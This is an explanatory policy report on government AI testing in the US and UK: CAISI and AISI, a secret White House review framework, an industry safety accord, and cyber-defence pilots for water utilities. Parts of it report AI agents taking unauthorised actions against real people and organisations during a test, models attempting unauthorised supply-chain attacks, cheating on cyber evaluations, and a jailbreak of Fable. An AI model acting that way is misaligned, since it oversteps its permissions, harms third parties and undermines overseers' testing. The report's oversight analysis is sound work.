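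The GLM-5.2 report is 21 pages long. It gives scores with margins of error, describes most of the tests and explains how CAISI set up each model. It also shows why a government should have its own tests. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test written by CAISI.

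On safeguards, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused cyber work presented as a longer technical task with no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. These findings are useful to a company choosing a model, and CAISI explained them without telling anyone how to do harm.

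The same report includes a few results for American models, because CAISI needed them for comparison. On a test of turning software flaws into attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. CAISI can evidently publish such scores for American models without endangering anyone, but it has not published a report dedicated to one since 2024.

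### A testing office without a law behind it

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements, but it continued testing for the government.

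The halt wasn't complete, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 24 November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on CAISI's page. The June instruction also can't explain why so few of the first 40 evaluations had been published by May. Some probably stayed unpublished because of commercial confidentiality, and others may have stayed unpublished because nobody was required to release them.

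No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. CAISI's leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The institute took the name CAISSI in autumn.

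In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

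Both could happen, but the second wouldn't help outsiders much if the reports stayed secret. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which would make the institute harder to abolish or sideline. To restore public reporting, Congress would also have to require it, with exceptions for dangerous details.

### What the British memoranda commit anyone to

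The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. That December, AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Courts don't normally enforce memoranda of this kind, so a developer that withheld its next model might embarrass itself but would probably face no legal penalty. AISI has called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations".

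AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. AISI's partnership covers testing for high-risk abilities, testing safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. The British institute seems to be in much the same legal position as the American one, because it too has no direct power to regulate.

There is little evidence that the memoranda led to practical trials. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), an article by the UK science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that a British government centre for coordinating cyber defence has explored how frontier models could protect public bodies. DSIT and the NCSC wanted to learn more than tests in artificial environments could tell them. This is a sensible next step, but it is unclear whether the work is connected to any of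 the memoranda.

The larger difference from the United States is in how much each institute can do and publish. Transformer found that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers choose what to include in these documents, so CAISI may have found weaknesses that they left out.

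AISI is also close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. AISI still publishes, so these ties don't have to stop a testing institute from publishing, though they may make it easier for someone to try to suppress its work.

AISI has publicly disclosed one of its own failures. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, and described the security changes it had made and those it still had to make. An institute that runs dangerous models on its computers needs to be this open, because outsiders bear some of the risk.

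### Zero Energy, a test that AISI published

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cyber test, a cyber range (a simulated computer network on which a model can practise attacks). In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company.

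The Zero Energy range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The network has separate sections for the company's ordinary business, its administration and its research. Unlike on earlier ranges, the designers planted no route for the attacker to find. Each model got a single objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and had to work out the rest without human help.

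*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the typical time and cost, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
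| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault in AISI's systems cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The models formed theories about how the network worked, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen similar behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI said the result had many limits. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest software fixes. Most real organisations are bigger and messier than Zero Energy and rely on cloud services, which it doesn't have.

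A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are inside a network, but provides little evidence about whether they could get in. The error doesn't invalidate the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

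Other limits could make the test understate what the models can do. Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could all improve the results, and AISI believes the models can probably do more than it has shown. So although the test overstates the danger to a well-watched company, a skilled criminal might be able to do more with the same model than the test suggests.

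AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It has also not published Zero Energy results for any other developer's newest models, though it expects to test some. Help Net Security describes the models' methods by field, such as cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. Readers can judge from this what sort of skill was involved, but it is far too little detail to repeat the attack. An institute also has good reason to keep private any working attack tools and the parts of a test it wants to reuse.

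Publication had an immediate use. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised British organisations to review any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also expected models with similar abilities to be available for anyone to download during 2027. Companies that have never dealt with OpenAI or AISI needed that warning, and a confidential briefing wouldn't have reached them. But both models were already on sale when the report came out, so it could not inform public debate about whether to release them.

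### Whether testers can judge companies they depend on

An institute that offends a developer may not get access to the developer's next model. Even without a threat, testers who want early access have a reason to soften or delay a report. AP makes a similar point about private evaluators, noting that the developers who hire them can limit what they see and then dispense with their work. A government institute has more standing than a private contractor, but under a voluntary agreement the developer still decides whether to grant it access.

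AISI's record is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. In September 2026, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards off, still featured in AISI's December report. The September finding is the better evidence of independence because, unlike a report that a model is extraordinarily capable, it can't also serve as an advertisement.

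Developers also benefit from cooperating, because the institutes find faults that the companies missed and a government test reassures customers. OpenAI has publicly asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. That support is welcome, but it also means that a company is lobbying for more funding for the body that tests it. Congress would do better to set CAISI's budget without OpenAI's involvement.

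In the United States, White House staff rather than developers told CAISI to stop publishing, and OpenAI was among those defending the center. Any plan to make testers independent of the companies therefore also has to protect the testers from the government.

Still, voluntary cooperation by today's developers is a poor substitute for a right of access. Without an agreement, an institute can test a model only after its public release, when safeguards make its abilities harder to measure and it is too late to prevent the release. The institute also can't easily show that a company has refused to cooperate. Zero Energy has results only for OpenAI's models, and readers can't tell whether other developers declined or AISI simply started with OpenAI. The institutes could reduce this doubt by publishing which developers they asked for access, when they asked, and whether they got it.

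A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would go further by having CAISI license and oversee outside organisations to audit models. According to Transformer, frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. This would still be an improvement, because companies could no longer decline scrutiny.

### Whether small staffs can keep up

CAISI has a regular budget of $10 million a year, plus a loan that raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million. AP puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's regular budget, which would be roughly $80 million. Both sums are small compared with what the companies spend on building the models.

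The Zero Energy result seems to support the pessimists. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

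A test can still be worth building if new models soon pass it. This one showed that two new models could do something their predecessor couldn't, and it led to a public warning within a day. At the median cost, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have come to about $2,000. The experts' five months of work was the expensive part. AISI now needs a harder range, because one that every new model passes can't be used to compare them.

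Marking the tests is getting harder too. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that earlier methods checked only the final answer, such as whether a model had booked the right flight. They would miss a serious mistake made along the way. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass may not show that a model has the ability being tested. Yet nobody can read all of a typical run on Zero Energy, which used 73 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. AISI has released free software that helps testers follow an agent's work and pick out what to examine closely, which should also help smaller institutes.

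FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under an agreement with CAISI. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. In most cases, models answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. An office of CAISI's size could hardly write every specialist test itself, so using outside developers is a reasonable way to stretch its budget, provided its own staff can check the questions and the marking.

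The two governments also agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and exchange research, and their July 2026 report on Kimi K3 shows that they still do. The partnership is more useful if both institutes can publish their results, because a developer or minister who dislikes one country's result can then compare it with the other's.

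## The unpublished White House framework for reviewing new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the intelligence agencies a leading role in reviewing unreleased AI models. CAISI, a civilian office, already tested such models under its own agreements with developers. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA to design a separate scheme in consultation with CAISI's parent department. The scheme was ready by early August. White House staff showed it to selected companies but did not publish it, so the public has had to judge it from the order's text, some leaks and the way officials treated new models that summer.

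### What the order sets up

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on new models begins with a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring a model's ability in cyber operations. The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

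The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides can choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to those partners, not before it goes on public sale. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier version gave the government 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also has no criteria for choosing partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. Being chosen has commercial value, because a bank that gets a flaw-finding model first can repair its software before its competitors do.

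Government access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, staff who might leak or steal, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Some are plainly necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. But the order doesn't specify who must keep what secret from whom. While a rule against leaking the model protects everyone, a rule against revealing that it did badly in review would mainly protect the developer and the officials who let it through.

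The requirement on "use" matters too, because the reviewers are also potential customers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA has an obvious use for a model that is good at breaking into networks, and the order leaves it to the framework to settle whether it may use a model for its own operations during the 30 days or only test it.

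Finally, the order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes this as a firm rejection of "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also observes that the government benchmark is just what a mandatory scheme would need.

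The disclaimer covers only that section of the order, and the general provisions preserve whatever powers the departments have under other laws. They also rule out any right that companies could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

### What leaked in August

The agencies had until 1 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that White House staff went over the completed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order doesn't require publication.

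What outsiders know of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that:

- a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms;
- open models, which anyone can download, are excluded, and nothing in the framework should be read as restricting them after release;
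- the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it;
- "employees" would have limited access to the model during the review;
- officials from several offices would carry out the review, and companies should submit models close to their final form.

The threshold may be missing because the order places it in the classified benchmark. A developer who can't tell whether a model qualifies can ask, but that is little help to a company that wants to know a year ahead, while deciding what to build.

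It is also unclear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan takes the phrase to mean the developer's staff. That would restrict developers considerably, because they use new models internally before selling them, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a 2026 breach of another AI company, Hugging Face. But the phrase might equally mean government staff, in which case the limit would be an ordinary security precaution.

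Nolan objects that leaving out open models excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. But a voluntary scheme could hardly have included them. DeepSeek has no reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, and CAISI can download and test the finished version. The exclusion matters more for American companies that release open models. Their models are not reviewed, but some of these companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

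*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the latest clear confirmation, reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The order remains the only official account of what the framework contains.

### When a request works like a licence

A company that needs a licence faces legal penalties if it acts before an official agrees. A voluntary scheme has no such penalty, but officials can get much the same result if they have some other power over the company and the company believes they might use it. The government's handling of three models in June and July 2026 is the best evidence on whether this happened.

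| Date | Model | What the government did | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred access by foreign nationals without a licence | Export controls |
| 25 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Reportedly asked for a launch limited to approved partners | Request |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Allowed release to a small set of approved organisations | Export controls |
| 30 June | Fable 5 | Relaxed the controls, so worldwide access resumed | Export controls |
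| 8 July | GPT-5.6 | Reportedly cleared a broad launch | Informal approval |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could have access to two of its models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

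Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and didn't specify the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company says it reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account against the letter, which the government had not published when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* examined the case.

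All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed. It still bears on the framework because the order's disclaimer left the Commerce Department's export powers intact. Anthropic had also cooperated by letting the US government, among others, try to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. That cooperation didn't give Anthropic the protection a licence normally gives its holder, who can point to the licence when an official objects later.

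OpenAI's case is the better test, because the government made only a request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. Quartz (2026) relayed a report that 20 partners would get access, and quoted a memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving customers individually. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", but saw it as the best path to a wider launch.

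Lutnick's part in both cases suggests that refusing would have been a serious risk for OpenAI, one Altman could see without being threatened. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with him on 24 June, twelve days after Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

However, Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, and that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons for a phased release. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* records that Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. So the request seems to have changed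 what OpenAI did, whether or not OpenAI would have refused if it had felt freer to.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". That goes a little beyond the evidence, since no developer is known to have refused a request and suffered for it. The delay was also short, with 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and the report that it could launch broadly. Still, OpenAI's wider launch had to wait for official approval, as it would under a licensing system.

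In some ways the informal version is worse for a developer than a formal licence. A licensing law would normally set out what standard applicants have to meet, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The unpublished framework finished in August may have supplied some of the missing rules, but companies that haven't seen it can't rely on them.

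### The argument over secrecy

The White House declined to comment on its plan to withhold the framework, but there are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A published threshold would show hostile intelligence services which cyber abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. A developer might also tune its model to score just below the threshold. The agencies have to keep the test questions private if they want to reuse them.

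All these reasons apply to the benchmark, but they are much weaker for the framework, which sets out who reviews a model and on what terms. The order does not classify the framework. The risk of gaming is an especially poor reason for keeping it from the public, because the companies with the strongest motive to game the review have already seen the rules.

Critics on the left and right want different things from regulation, but both object to this scheme's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more burdensome than anything under Biden.

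One complaint is that the framework favours the largest developers. They have already been told the rules, while a start-up that expects to reach the frontier next year still needs to know how to store a model for review and when its staff might lose access. The framework's direct effects may put the largest developers at a disadvantage, though, since the leading companies must wait for a review and those with less advanced models do not. Just Security argues more generally that a voluntary scheme may strengthen both industry and the White House, so the willingness of six or seven big companies to take part is weak evidence that it benefits anyone else.

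Critics also complain that there is no outside check. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Neither group offers evidence that this has happened. But the partners and the criteria for choosing them are not public, so a court or a rival company would struggle to discover it if it did.

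Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to allies such as Britain, whose institute AISI depends on such sharing to test models before release. Axios asked the European Union and Britain about access under the framework, but the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

Several senators have written to the administration asking for information. In the House, Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. She told Nolan that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would have less reason than the NSA to classify its procedures, and it would have no spying operations that might benefit from a new model.

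But civilian control alone wouldn't guarantee openness. CAISI is a civilian office, and White House officials told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. A law would also have to require publication and give companies a way to challenge a decision. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar arrangement, in which the president would have a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. That would give the government more formal power than the order does, but officials would have to justify using it.

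### The accord on self-policing

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI publicly signed a second voluntary arrangement, an accord on the companies' own safety controls. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord doesn't replace the framework or reveal its contents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, partly to ensure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

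Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now the accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

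The accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the defence official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company agreed to do.

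| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

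The external auditor is the most valuable addition, because an outsider may notice what a company's own staff overlook. But the company hires the auditor, which makes the auditor less independent. The dates are also in an awkward order. Auditors arrive a month before the companies must have minimum standards, and the board committees may meet to review compliance on or before the day those standards take effect. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

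The commitments remain voluntary, but these dates are public, so it is easier to notice if a company misses one. The board deadline is softer than the rest because the companies only "will aim" to meet it, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA.

The companies have also promised to announce their roadmaps, so outsiders should soon learn what controls each one plans to introduce and when. Neither the accord nor the December steps include a promise to publish the auditors' names, the minimum standards or the audit findings. The auditors report to the board committee. If one of them found that a model had broken into another firm's network, the company could keep every commitment in the accord without telling anyone outside the boardroom, as long as it fixed the fault.

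## Cyber defence pilots for water, power and local government

AI models that find software flaws help whoever uses them first, and small public utilities are rarely the first to use them. By autumn 2026, three programmes were using such models, or help from the companies that have them, to protect public systems, and a fourth had been proposed. Two of the three are government programmes. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) checks government code with an Anthropic model, and the White House and Texas run a pilot for water utilities with services donated by companies. The third is a company programme, in which OpenAI offers its tools to state and local bodies through a nonprofit. Under the proposed programme, set out in a bill, CISA would buy AI for utilities with public money.

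### The attacks of July 2026

In late July 2026, hackers hit roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota within 48 hours, according to *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The city of Braham had to shut down its well and treatment plant for several hours. In Cape May County, New Jersey, staff went out to turn valves and run pumps by hand. Investigators suspect hackers linked to Iran.

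Counts of the attacks differ. By 30 July the FBI had received reports from 27 providers in at least seven states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas* (2026). A month later, Axios's *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) put the number of states at at least 12.

The hackers don't seem to have needed advanced AI. Gottheimer says they found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logged in and locked the operators out. He also cites a CISA finding that more than one in ten water systems have a critical vulnerability, and that over 80 per cent of those vulnerabilities included software flaws discovered before 2017. A utility in that position needs someone with time to install old updates and take its pumps off the internet more urgently than it needs a model that discovers new flaws.

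New flaws will matter more as attackers get better models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly, and gave it to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the think tank CSIS, finds that, by most assessments, China will have similar models within about a year, if it doesn't already.

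Few utilities could keep up. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, and 97 per cent of them serve small or mid-sized communities. These systems often have only a handful of employees and no full-time security staff. Local governments are not much better off. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80 per cent of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

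### CISA's use of Mythos Preview

CISA is the Homeland Security agency that helps protect federal networks and the country's essential services. In April it did not have access to Mythos Preview, although other agencies were already using the model. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had also lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the president's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs.

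Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported on 11 June that officials were considering having CISA use the model to scan federal agencies' networks. Six days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the agency had had access for about a week, without clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model.

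By July, a CISA team that runs security assessments and hacking exercises was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for bugs in government code, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. In February, CISA's parent department had ordered its staff to block Anthropic's tools.

The reported scanning covers the government's own code, so it could help a small town only indirectly, for instance if CISA found a flaw in software that utilities also use and warned them. At a June hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the subcommittee's chair promised to watch closely how CISA carries out its duties under that month's executive order on frontier models. Anthropic didn't answer Reuters' questions about the scanning, and a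 CISA representative offered to check and then stopped replying. Outsiders therefore don't know what CISA pays, if anything, or whether Anthropic can see the code.

### The Texas water pilot

On 31 August Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, launched Project Watershed 250. Cairncross's office leads the project and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency set up in 2025, oversees the work. CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are federal partners. In January 2024 a Russian group got into the controls of three small Texas water utilities, according to testimony by Wright published by the House science committee. Storage tanks overflowed and tens of thousands of gallons of water were lost.

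The companies use friendly hackers to test a utility's defences ("red teaming") and then help it fix any weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*. They also supply AI tools, and utilities pay nothing. Axios names 13 companies, most of which sell conventional security products or cloud services. Google is the only one of the four developers with Pentagon prototype agreements to take part, so the pilot mainly tests donated security work that includes some AI.

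Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* counts more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants in the state. It gives an email address for those who want to join, but doesn't explain how the command will choose among them. MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas* found that the official announcement didn't give the number of utilities, the participating companies or an end date.

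Reports disagree about the length of the pilot. Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026) and most other reports say six months, so the pilot would run to the end of February 2027. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive describes a 60-day pilot followed by a nationwide expansion. Sixty days would hardly be long enough to find a utility's weaknesses, fix them and test again.

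Cairncross says the aim is to "find out what works", but neither he nor Texas Cyber Command has explained how they will measure success. The command's chief, Timothy White, already talks about what will happen "when" the project succeeds.

Under the Biden administration, the EPA required security audits of water systems, but withdrew the rule after some Republican-led states challenged it in court. A voluntary pilot avoids that legal dispute and can start at once. However, it reaches only utilities that apply, and towns with nobody free to work on security may also lack the time to do so.

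### OpenAI's pilot for state and local defenders

The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, about cyber threats and helps them respond to attacks. On 3 September the nonprofit and OpenAI announced a pilot in which some of these bodies will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and repair them. The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

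No federal agency runs this programme, though CISA helped pay for MS-ISAC until it ended its agreement with the nonprofit in 2025. *Senate Bill Seeks to Restore Funding for Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Edwards, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner to restore the funding at $50 million a year. The bill would also require CISA to tell Congress how many members had rejoined and what was keeping others out. Meanwhile, MS-ISAC is getting help from a company that would like its members as customers.

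The pilot is part of a much larger offer. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its cyber defence service, for organisations with small security budgets, including utilities, local governments and community banks. One tier of the service uses OpenAI's ordinary models, and another gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI checks applicants before giving them access.

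Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI sets their prices, so the offer probably costs it much less than $1 billion. The company has not disclosed how many organisations are in the first MS-ISAC group.

### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 21 September with two Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. Under the bill, Homeland Security would work through CISA to buy AI and provide technical help for operators of essential services (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Operators would apply, and CISA would have to favour those that are nonprofit, publicly owned, rural or small. The bill authorises $100 million from 2027 to 2031, after which the programme would end.

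An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate funding law. Even the full sum would give each of the country's water systems only about $130 a year if it were split equally among them, with nothing left for power companies or hospitals.

That might still buy a useful amount of AI, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168. Gottheimer argues that towns can't afford the AI they need for this work, but using a model may soon cost less than checking each finding, installing the update and making sure the pumps still run. The technical help in the bill could therefore be worth more to a small utility than the model.

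Neither Starks nor Gottheimer's office describes any duty to publish results or any limit on what a supplier may do with a utility's data. Federal purchasing would bring some protection because there would be a contract and a price. But OMB's ban on training commercial AI with agency data was written for information that agencies supply. Much of the data in these pilots would come from town water departments, so CISA's contracts would need to protect that data too.

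The bill has not become law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, which covers his 17 November speech, reports no progress on the bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. House Republicans have introduced four AI security bills of their own, listed in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, but none offers utilities free models.

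Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a second AI Cyber Defense Act, separate from Gottheimer's, on 22 October. It would have NIST develop voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### The four arrangements compared

| | CISA and Mythos | Texas pilot | OpenAI and MS-ISAC | Gottheimer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose programme | Federal government | Federal and state government | Company and nonprofit | Federal government, if passed |
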